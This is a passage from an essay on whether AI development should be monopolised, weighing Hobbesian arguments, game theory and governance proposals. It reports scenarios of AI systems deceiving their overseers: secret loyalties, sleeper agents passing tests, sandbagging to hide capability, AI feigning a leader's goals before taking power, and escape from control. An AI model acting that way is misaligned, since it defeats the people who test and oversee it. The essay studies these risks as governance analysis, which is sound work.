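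Locke did accept absolute power for a limited purpose. A general may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and may hang him for refusing, but he may not take a penny of the soldier's money. This limit holds because someone above the general can punish him for stealing.

### Whether subjects can create an absolute sovereign

The philosopher Jean Hampton argued in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that Hobbes's own premises rule out the absolute sovereign he wanted. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993) summarizes her reasoning. Hobbes's main argument requires people to give up all their rights, which would leave them in the position of slaves. But his views on psychology and ethics imply that nobody can give up the right of self-defense, so subjects cannot surrender all their rights to the sovereign.

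Hobbes himself lists things a subject may refuse to do. A man justly condemned to death may still resist his executioners. A suspect need not confess without a promise of pardon, and a soldier may sometimes refuse to fight if he sends a capable substitute.

These exceptions can expand, because people who may resist when their lives are in danger have to judge for themselves when that is, and they may decide that the sovereign no longer protects them well enough to deserve obedience. *Resisting the Scaffold* cites the political theorist Alan Ryan, who concludes that Hobbes leaves each individual the right to decide whether obedience is worth it. Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism. Some critics used the phrase for a different charge, that any rebels who defeated the sovereign would automatically gain the right to rule. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*,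 rejects that charge, but this does not settle how much the right of self-defense allows.

Hampton thought Hobbes had a fallback position in which the sovereign has limited power and acts as the subjects' agent, much as a lawyer acts for a client. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger doubts that this solves the problem. Hampton attributes conflict in the state of nature partly to short-sighted people, who do not see or do not care about the long-term benefits of cooperation. Zenzinger argues that such people could not manage the bargaining or voting needed to choose a ruler. The prudent would have to choose one and force the rest to submit, so the short-sighted would live under a conqueror. Similarly, if a few countries set up an AI monopoly and imposed it on the others, it might act as its founders' agent but rule the other countries.

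Zenzinger also discusses how a new ruler gets anyone to enforce his orders. Everybody wants dangerous criminals caught, but each person would rather someone else did it. Hampton thought enough people would help if they saw that their help was needed, while Zenzinger doubted that short-sighted people would. AI could solve this problem for a ruler by doing the policing, but replacing human enforcers would also remove a restraint on him, because they can stop enforcing his orders.

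Hampton's argument is about rights, and a right of self-defense is of little use to one person facing an army. The right restrains a ruler in practice only if many subjects resist together, or if the people he orders to attack them refuse.

### Rulers who need no one's help

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this protection.

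Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them. This could begin without a plot. During a crisis, an army might hurriedly buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which to obey when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Training them to refuse is difficult because officials may not want a robot to decide whether an order is legal.

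AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems. He could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. If the army eventually bought the company's systems, its tests could come too late, because systems that were already disloyal could have put great effort into passing them. Researchers have built simple "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception still easy to detect, but expected this to become much harder.

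Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack the army's robots, design new weapons or plan an ordinary political takeover. They might also tell the AI to do badly on tests to hide how capable it was. Executives in a company or a government project could justify this exclusive access as a security measure.

Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI. In one of its fictional scenarios, the American government puts all such work under a director named Nathan Reeves. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon. He makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself on the advice of an AI system that only he can use. Outside testers don't detect this because their AI is much weaker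 than his. Reeves, who might have told himself throughout that he was making the world safer, orders combat robots to surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI-enabled coups would require AI far more advanced than the systems of the time. Having several companies develop AI would not eliminate the risk, since the head of any one of them could attempt a coup. Forethought believes that precautions could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. It advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of the Hobbesian argument could accept that advice and reply that centralization is necessary.

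AI strengthens Locke's objection to absolute rule but weakens his remedy. Locke compared an absolute ruler to a selfish owner who protects his animals because he needs their work. A ruler with an AI workforce would lack even that reason to protect his subjects, and strikes would not hurt him much. Locke's last resort was for the people to remove a government that betrayed them, which they can't do if AI has replaced human soldiers.

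### How power could corrupt the monopolist

A monopolist could become dangerous without a coup. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. If they cheat or bully, other people can stop trading with them, criticize them or vote them out. An institution far stronger than everyone else would face much less of this pressure. It would also attract people who want power for its own sake, and some of them might be good at winning control of it.

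Even a sovereign committed to safety might abuse its power. Leaders who sincerely believe that any rival could destroy the world can justify doing a great deal to stop rivals, including spying on critics or postponing the date they are supposed to give up power. Few people would entrust absolute power over everyone to any AI system that developers now know how to build. There is not much more reason to entrust it to a person, since nobody can reliably tell beforehand who would use it well.

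Some of the pressure could remain if many countries governed the monopoly together, because their representatives would still depend on one another and each could object to what the others wanted. This would protect ordinary citizens only if the representatives had to answer to those citizens.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination suggests that even a benevolent monopolist harms everyone outside the monopoly, because they lose some freedom as soon as it gains the power to dominate them. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. But people who live through an AI race are also at the mercy of executives and officials they can't control. A monopoly might replace several such masters with one, so they would lose less freedom than people who had no master before.

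### Fewer chances to catch a mistake

Removing rivals also removes people who might notice that an AI system is misaligned. Suppose each developer that examines a system has an independent 30% chance of finding a hidden flaw. A single developer would miss the flaw 70% of the time, while four would all miss it only 24% of the time. Rival developers could also help contain the system if it escaped.

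The benefit of having rivals might be smaller than it seems, because competitors rarely let one another examine their best systems. A monopolist could also have several teams check one another's work, but a leader who wanted to hide something could give them all the same orders. Forethought warns that a project far ahead of everyone else might be the only one with enough expertise to examine its own systems.

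Tyranny and loss of control can also happen one after the other. A leader might attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals. If the coup succeeded, the systems could then take power from him.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Someone could accept that a monopoly makes tyranny more likely and still want one if it prevents enough catastrophes. Let *a* be the amount by which the monopoly lowers the chance of catastrophe, and *b* the amount by which it raises the chance of tyranny. If *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be and *T* is how bad the tyranny would be, the monopoly is worth accepting only if

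*aC* > *bT*.

Suppose a monopoly would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% and raise the chance of tyranny by 30 percentage points. The monopoly is then worth having only if tyranny is less than half as bad as catastrophe. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should reject it, because it raises the chance that one or the other happens.

The result depends on what these numbers include. If trying to set up the monopoly itself carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk falls only to about 10%, and tyranny has to be less than about a third as bad as catastrophe. If only a third of the catastrophes that the monopoly prevents would have been extinctions, and the world would have recovered fairly well from the rest, the monopoly's main benefit is cutting the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. Tyranny then has to be less than about a sixth as bad as extinction.

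Other changes to the example favor the monopoly. A world of competing developers already has some chance of tyranny, so only the chance that the monopoly adds should count against it. Scher and colleagues feared that a handful of people at one company could end up in control of a superintelligence, and Cotra described how a company could overpower its government. If the chance of tyranny is 20% without a monopoly and 35% with one, the monopoly adds only 15 percentage points. The trade in the original example is then worth making as long as tyranny is even slightly less bad than catastrophe.

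### Whether a tyranny would end

Supporters of a monopoly can reply that people living under a tyrant, or their descendants, may one day be free, whereas extinction is permanent. This difference could matter more than how likely each outcome is.

Suppose humanity would otherwise have 10,000 good years ahead of it. Extinction would destroy the value of all of them, and tyranny would destroy 80% of the value of each year it lasted. With the original figures of 15 and 30 points, the answer depends on how long the tyranny lasts:

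| Length of the tyranny | Its badness compared with extinction | Is the monopoly worth accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 years | 8% | Yes |
| 6,250 years | 50% | Break-even |
| 10,000 years | 80% | No |

If the tyranny would last either a century or forever, the monopoly is worth accepting as long as the chance that it lasts forever is below about 62%. Even a tyranny of a thousand years would not change the answer for someone who weighs every future year equally. But for someone who counts only the next hundred years, a century of tyranny is 80% as bad as extinction, and the monopoly is not worth accepting even if the tyranny is certain to end afterward.

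Opponents of a monopoly can answer that AI might make tyranny permanent. Past tyrannies ended when the tyrant died, his officials or soldiers turned against him, his subjects rebelled, or he lost a war. AI could stop any of these events from ending a tyranny. A dead ruler's AI systems might continue to pursue his goals, AI soldiers and officials might never turn against him, and no foreign army could defeat a government with a worldwide AI monopoly. Forethought thinks that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely, and that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might eventually give them control of the rest of the world.

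A small drop in the yearly chance that a tyranny ends could make it last much longer. If a tyranny has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average and has only a 13% chance of surviving for a century. If AI reduces the yearly chance to 0.01%, the average rises to 10,000 years. We can't tell from history which figure is closer, because no past ruler could do without human help. A tyranny could also end in ways that AI does not prevent. The ruler might change his mind or quarrel with the few people who share his power, or his AI systems might stop working as he intended.

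How bad life would be under the tyranny also matters. If the tyrant left most people fairly comfortable and destroyed only 40% of the value of each year, the monopoly would be worth accepting even if the tyranny never ended. But a tyranny could be worse than extinction if it made most lives not worth living. If each year under it were 1.5 times as bad as a year lost to extinction, the monopoly would be worth accepting only if the chance of the tyranny being permanent was below about a third.

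The chance of escaping a tyranny may be easier to influence than the harm a tyrant would choose to do. In the original example, a safeguard that cut the chance of the tyranny being permanent from 80% to 40% would turn a bad trade into a good one, even if it made tyranny no less likely.

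## How order can exist without a sovereign

The choice between catastrophe and tyranny arises only if rivals without a sovereign cannot restrain one another. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes himself gives a reason to think they sometimes can. He answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Nobody survives the state of nature without allies, Hobbes replies, and a known promise-breaker will find allies only if they misjudge him. People may therefore keep their word because of how others will later respond, even without a sovereign to punish them. Most formal models of AI races leave out these later responses, because each developer in them chooses only once.

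### Repeated games

Suppose two developers play a prisoner's dilemma every year. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, racing is better whatever the other does. But suppose each developer holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A developer that races first gets 2 more that year than if both had held back, and 2 less in every later year.

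Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), and cheating is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The weight *δ* reflects both patience and the chance of another round. A developer that values next year at 90% of this year, but sees only a 50% chance that the contest will still be open, has a *δ* of 0.45 and will cheat. If both developers know which round is the last, cooperation can fail in every round. Neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

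Even patient developers may not cooperate. If each expects the other to race every year, a developer that holds back only lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0. Repetition thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a trust game, where cooperation can last but someone has to start it.

### Cooperation in practice

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how cooperation gets started by running computer tournaments, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Entrants submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times, with the same payoffs as above. One of the simplest programs, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 62, even though entrants in the second knew the results of the first. It never outscored its opponent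 in a match, but it won overall because so many opponents cooperated with it.

Tit for tat punishes only briefly, so it works only if players care more about the future. Defecting once gains a player 2, and returning to cooperation means losing 3 in the next round, so cheating is profitable unless *δ* is at least two-thirds. An accidental defection also makes two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other, and they average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Very patient players can avoid such feuds by randomly forgiving up to a third of defections without making cheating worthwhile. An AI inspectorate that sometimes mistakes a legal training run for an illegal one would need similar tolerance.

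In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared resources for centuries without ruining them or submitting to a Hobbesian power. Some environmental writers had concluded that only such a power could stop people from ruining the pastures and fisheries they shared. William Ophuls called the choice "Leviathan or oblivion". In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Compliance was easy to check, and the official who fined violators kept half the fine. Users of long-lasting systems like this one typically helped make the rules, watched one another, punished first offenses lightly and had an easy way to settle disputes. Ostrom also described failures, including fisheries in Turkey where too many groups of fishers competed without effective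 limits on their catch.

With James Walker and Roy Gardner, she then tested Hobbes's remark about covenants and swords in the laboratory. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), groups of students who could not talk to one another overused a shared resource. Allowing them to fine one another, but still not talk, helped little because the fines used up much of what they gained. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the maximum possible. Enforcement helped, as Hobbes argued, but group members could carry it out jointly, without a sovereign.

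Robert Ellickson, a law professor, found something similar among neighbors in Shasta County, California. In *Order Without Law* (1991), he reported that ranchers whose cattle strayed onto other people's land hardly ever turned to lawyers, and that many misunderstood the law. Neighbors put up with small losses because they expected things to even out. If someone's cattle kept straying, they gossiped about him, and later might threaten to harm the animals. But when a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver and rancher were usually strangers, and they did use lawyers and insurers. Ellickson thought close-knit groups tend to develop rules that serve their own members, but not necessarily anyone else. AI companies could also develop rules that suited them but left the public in danger.

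Both the villagers and the ranchers lived under governments that would have stepped in if a quarrel had turned into a war. *After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, is closer to the case of rival states. It argues that international institutions can help governments cooperate without forcing them to. They show governments what the others are doing, make new agreements easier to reach, and give each government a reputation worth protecting. Governments also keep institutions that a hegemon helped to create, because maintaining them is easier than creating new ones. Snidal's small group of large states could use such institutions to share the work of keeping order.

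Keohane's own evidence was mixed. The main oil-importing countries had set up the International Energy Agency after the embargo of 1973. When the Iranian revolution cut supplies in 1979, they bid against one another anyway, and prices more than doubled. They did better after Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, when the agency encouraged them to use their stocks instead of rushing to buy. These countries were mostly American allies with similar economies, whereas the United States and China have much less in common and more to fear from each other.

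In all these cases of successful cooperation, people expected to keep dealing with one another and could usually find out who had cheated. They could also punish a cheater without losing more than they were willing to lose. Most importantly, they survived the cheating. If a villager in Törbel sent one cow too many to the pasture, the others could still graze their cows there.

### Restraints without a ruler

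The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts more of Hobbes's diagnosis than Ostrom or Keohane did. He thinks anarchy among states with nuclear weapons is intolerable, but denies that a sovereign is the only solution. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy. He calls the alternative negarchy, an arrangement in which all the parties restrain one another and nobody rules over them.

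His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up war with one another but kept their own militias. The federal government had a small army, and Congress, the president and the courts could check one another. Hobbes would have expected this division of power to end in civil war, as it did in 1861. But the union had lasted more than seventy years by then, and the states would hardly have joined if they had been required to submit to an absolute ruler.

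Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, explains why he doesn't expect a world state to end the nuclear danger. States used to form when one group conquered its neighbors, but nuclear weapons have made it much easier for countries to destroy than to conquer one another. A common enemy can also unite people, but humanity as a whole has none. He therefore wants governments to accept increasingly strict mutual restraints while they reduce their nuclear forces and make them slower to use. For example, a global agency could hold part of the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons, so that it could prevent a launch but not carry one out alone.

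Deudney and Devanshu Singh discussed superintelligence in *Bounding Superpowers*, a 2024 article in Isonomia Quarterly. One way to apply the theory would be to design advanced chips that run a very large training job only when several governments have each supplied a key. Any one of those governments could block the job. The body that administered the keys would have no dangerous AI of its own and much less power than MAGIC would have. Amodei's speed limits, like the slower weapons Deudney wants, would give people more time to notice a mistake.

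The comparison with nuclear weapons fails if superintelligence makes conquest easy again. Mutual restraints last because each party can resist the others, and a country whose AI could disarm everyone else might stop complying. The restraints would therefore have to take effect before any country had that ability. Deudney is not optimistic about the timing even for nuclear weapons. He once thought that their use in war would shock governments into reform, but now fears that it could lead to more arms racing and more nuclear attacks. An AI disaster could likewise make governments race harder.

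### A coalition of AI systems

Mutual restraint could also work among AI systems. Despite its name, the "AI Leviathan" that Dan Hendrycks proposed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is a coalition with no ruler. (His later work relies more on states deterring one another by threatening sabotage.)

Hendrycks based the idea on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how early humans dealt with bullies. In many species the strongest male dominates the group, but early humans could gang up on such a male, and weapons let a weak person kill a strong one. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hobbes also started from the fact that the weak can kill the strong, but he concluded that people need a ruler, while in Boehm's account it helped them live without one.

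The AI systems in the coalition would have different goals but a shared interest in stopping any one of them from dominating the rest. Hendrycks wants developers to build ways for the systems to cooperate openly from the start. He contrasts this with the internet, whose designers did not plan for security and whose users have been patching it ever since.

As Hendrycks concedes, the coalition fails once one member outweighs the rest combined. This could take only about 23 months if ten systems start out equal and one improves 10% a month faster than the others. Weapons helped early humans because everybody was easy to kill, but a robust AI system might have few vulnerabilities that weaker systems could exploit.

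A coalition that worked well would be dangerous in another way, because its members could cooperate against people. Hendrycks therefore thinks AI systems should depend on humans, and he points to partnerships in nature as a model. The algae inside corals give their hosts up to 90% of the organic material they produce, and get shelter and nutrients in return. But people have little to offer an advanced AI system. Developers could build systems that function properly only if people are doing well, but Hendrycks expects competition to favor systems that find a way around that dependence. He still thinks a group of AI systems with different goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful one.

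### Dispersed control and resilience

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, also wants to keep power dispersed among people. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a careful company or an AI system. He believes the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. He thinks an AI system cannot replace democratic decisions, however good its character is.

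Barak doesn't expect power to disperse by itself. In the 1970s, hobbyists in California hoped that small computers would free people from the expensive machines of companies like IBM, and personal computers partly fulfilled that hope. AI has been moving the other way, toward larger data centers that few can afford. He worries that power will end up with a few organizations, or with AI itself, unless people and legislators choose otherwise. He also doubts that a temporary monopoly would lead to a decentralized future, given how often violent revolutions end in authoritarian rule.

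Barak answers the security argument with historical examples. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but Barak thinks that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. He recommends investing in safeguards and using evidence to judge how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work. This is good advice about dangers that people can survive and learn from. But a country can recover from underestimating spies, so the examples do not settle what to do about a danger that might kill most people the first time.

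In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a more practical reason not to rely on a monopoly. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society needs defenses that work even when dangerous AI has spread. They call resilience the most neglected of these defenses, meaning the ability to limit the damage from an attack or accident and recover from it, for example by running a hospital on paper records while its computers are down.

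Resilience makes it easier to cooperate without a sovereign because it makes cheating survivable. Unlike retaliation, it also works against an attacker nobody has identified. But it takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues think there will be time, because people and organizations change more slowly than AI does, and because AI agents are much worse at open-ended work than at tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, developers have many rounds of interaction left, though there may be only a few if AI soon speeds up its own development.

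Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are so far adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. A power company becomes less resilient when it depends on AI it can't safely switch off, whoever controls the AI.

### When cooperation fails

Repeated games stop supporting cooperation when others can't see the cheating. Suppose a cheating developer keeps racing until its rival notices, and that the rival has a chance *d* of noticing each year. With the payoffs above, cooperation lasts only if

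*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

If the rival always notices, the threshold is 0.5, as before. If it notices half the time, the threshold rises to 0.67, and if it notices a tenth of the time, to 0.91. If it never notices, no amount of patience is enough.

Cooperation also fails when a single defection can end the game. Suppose a developer that cheats has a chance *q* of gaining permanent dominance within a year, which gives it 5 every year from then on. Otherwise its rival notices and both race forever. Cooperation then requires

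*δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5.

If *q* is 20%, the threshold is 0.625. If *q* is more than 50%, even a perfectly patient developer will cheat, because dominance would bring benefits in the distant future too. Resilience helps by lowering *q*. Forgiveness becomes much more dangerous, because the defection that a developer forgives might be the one that gives its rival dominance.

AI dangers differ in how closely they match these two cases:

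| Danger | Can others notice in time? | Can they respond afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer skips agreed safety tests | Yes, if inspectors have access | Yes |
| An ordinary cyberattack | Often, but finding the attacker can take longer | Usually |
| A secret training run | Depends on how many chips it needs | Yes, unless it produces a decisive lead |
| A developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model | Not before publication | They can punish the developer but cannot recall the copies |
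| Someone releases an engineered pathogen | Perhaps not | Too late for many victims |
| A developer gains a decisive military lead | Perhaps | Probably not |
| A superintelligence escapes human control | Perhaps not | Probably not |

Repeated cooperation can handle the dangers at the top of the table fairly well, including much of what developers do in an ordinary race. It helps least against a person who wants to release a pathogen and doesn't care what happens next. He is not in a repeated game with anyone, so the only options are to deny him the means or limit the damage.

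A sovereign would not necessarily do better where cooperation fails. It can't punish a secret project it hasn't found, and punishment is useless once a superintelligence has escaped. But it could search buildings and seize chips without first getting its rivals to agree. This advantage is largest when violations are hard to find from outside and a single one could be fatal.

Some of the worst outcomes also follow many smaller choices. A developer loses control of a superintelligence only once, but before that it may have skipped dozens of tests, ignored warnings from its staff or kept inspectors out. Its rivals can respond to each of these choices, for instance by refusing to sell it chips until it lets the inspectors back in. Repeated cooperation may therefore work even against a catastrophe that would make further cooperation impossible, as long as AI does not advance from harmless to uncontrollable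 between two inspections.

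## Narrow monopolies and the conditions for accepting one

People who fear both a race and an all-powerful monopolist sometimes propose a compromise that gives one body exclusive control over only the most dangerous activities. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants divided atomic work this way, but no government carried out their plan. Two other narrow monopolies took effect, one over smallpox virus and one over the material for atomic bombs.

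### Smallpox and fissile material

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. About 75 laboratories had the virus in the mid-1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded them to destroy or hand over their samples, and by 1984 only two admitted to having any, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to Vector, a research center in Siberia, in 1994.

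A WHO committee has to approve any research with the live virus, and WHO inspectors visit both laboratories every two years. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's DNA. These rules don't apply to most other research on viruses.

Doctors have found no case of smallpox since 1978, but the monopoly on the virus was never complete. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live virus. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the program had secretly produced smallpox virus by the ton. Inspectors who visited only the official laboratory in Moscow would have missed this. Canadian researchers later built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, and anyone who can build smallpox the same way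 does not need a sample.

The two laboratories were supposed to keep the virus only temporarily. WHO's member states planned to have it destroyed in 1999, postponed this to 2002, and then dropped the deadline so that research on vaccines and drugs could continue, and both governments still have the virus.

WHO has no army to enforce its rules on smallpox virus, which have lasted largely because so few people want the virus. It has no commercial use, so a country gives up little by going without it, but a country might lose a great deal by going without powerful AI.

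The American monopoly on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, covered something people did want. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of this material in the United States and of nearly all the plants that made it. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to sell the ore. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the Commission.

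Congress relaxed the government's nuclear monopoly in steps. In 1954 it let companies own reactors under license, although they had to lease the fuel from the government. In 1964 it let them own the fuel too. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the agency had been both promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

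This history shows that a legislature can dissolve a monopoly on a dangerous technology when the monopolist has no means of resisting. But by 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, so Congress was giving up something that had already lost much of its value. The Commission also did harm, in a way that fits Locke's complaint about kings, because even a monopolist with a narrow mandate can be a judge in its own case. It assured people who lived downwind of its Nevada test site that the fallout was not dangerous, and in 1990 Congress apologized and offered compensation to some who had developed cancer.

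### One project for the largest training runs

Tom Davidson of Forethought has sketched a similar division for AI in the West. A single project would do all the largest pre-training runs, the first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It would test the resulting models for catastrophic risks and could train AI agents to help with its own research, but it could do nothing else. More than five companies would compete to adapt its models, sell access to them and build products.

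Western developers would then no longer race to train the biggest model. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits and its best AI for political lobbying. Davidson says more work is needed to find out whether anyone could enforce these limits.

The project would still have the newest models before anyone else, along with agents that could improve them. A leader planning an AI-enabled coup would want both, and a ban on selling products would not stop him. One remedy would be to make the project give the companies each model by a fixed deadline, so that it never got far ahead of them. But if five companies each held the weights, thieves would have six places to steal them from instead of one. The companies could instead adapt the models on the project's servers, which would reduce the risk of theft but let the project cut off any company it disliked.

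### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives several governments a share of control. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. No member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. The project could change this limit, which is a thousand times the one Scher and colleagues proposed.

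Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. The proposal encourages China to join, but not as a founder.

The model for this is Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system and which Forethought studied in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Its members began in 1964 with an interim agreement that gave the United States most of the votes, and replaced it in 1973 with a permanent one that gave other countries more say. The AGI project would also be interim, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States needed other countries to send their telephone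 calls through Intelsat's satellites, whereas a country that controlled AGI might not need its partners.

Voting power would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies could not vote. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes.

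The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States. Before anyone buys the last 23%, or if companies buy all of it, only 77% of the ownership carries votes. If the project counts only those votes, the United States has 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this.

The physical safeguards look stronger. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down the data centers. If technically possible, the founders would also encrypt the weights and each hold a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

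Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 10% chance of supporting an abuse of the system and a 90% chance of supporting a good use. At least six would support the abuse about once in 16,000 times, and the good use 99% of the time. If all nine had to agree, they would approve the good use only 39% of the time. These figures depend heavily on the founders deciding independently. If five of them always followed the United States, the chance of abuse would go back up to 10%.

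The project's mandate is narrow in what it forbids others to do, but the project would eventually build superintelligence and decide who could use it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. It therefore argues for a coalition of democracies over a single government, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. In one survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part.

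Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but says many of the details are probably wrong. One of its main doubts is whether well-regulated private companies would concentrate power less.

### Licensing in the 2026 bills

Three proposals in the US Congress would regulate those companies without taking anything from them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

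Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the purest licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

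Under the SAFE AI Act, a regulator could try to prevent an intelligence explosion, the danger that most worries supporters of a monopoly, without owning any models. The act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and how much the company invests in developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

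| | Davidson's single project | Forethought's international project | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train the largest models | The project | The project, and others with its approval | Any developer that meets federal standards |
| Who owns the models | The project, with companies adapting them | The project | The developers |
| What a corrupt leader would control | The newest models | The newest models, unless other founders shut them down | One company's models, or the power to block other companies' models |

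Licensing depends on tests that may not be good enough. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends an earlier plan to license private testers, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet and nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to be called safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have the government do the testing first, because a private testing industry will take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a check before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. That seems achievable with only about five leading companies. The lack of good tests is not a reason to prefer a monopoly, since a monopolist would not know when its own models were safe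 either.

Delay is a more serious problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would fall to about a fifth in 18 months, so a computing threshold that looked right when the president signed the law would be about five times too high when it took effect. American law also does not bind Chinese developers, so licensing at home would leave the race between states unchanged.

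### Whether a narrow mandate stays narrow

All these plans separate dangerous AI from the rest. This is harder than identifying smallpox, where a sample either is variola virus or isn't, because many of an AI model's abilities serve both attack and defense. Most plans therefore use the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger.

Training compute is a stand-in that misses much of what makes a model capable. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a study by Davidson and colleagues of improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most of these helped as much as multiplying training compute by five, and many cost less than 1% as much as the training. Two of them would be worth a factor of 25 if their effects fully multiplied. In Davidson's sketch, companies could therefore make a model much more dangerous after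 the project had tested it and handed it over.

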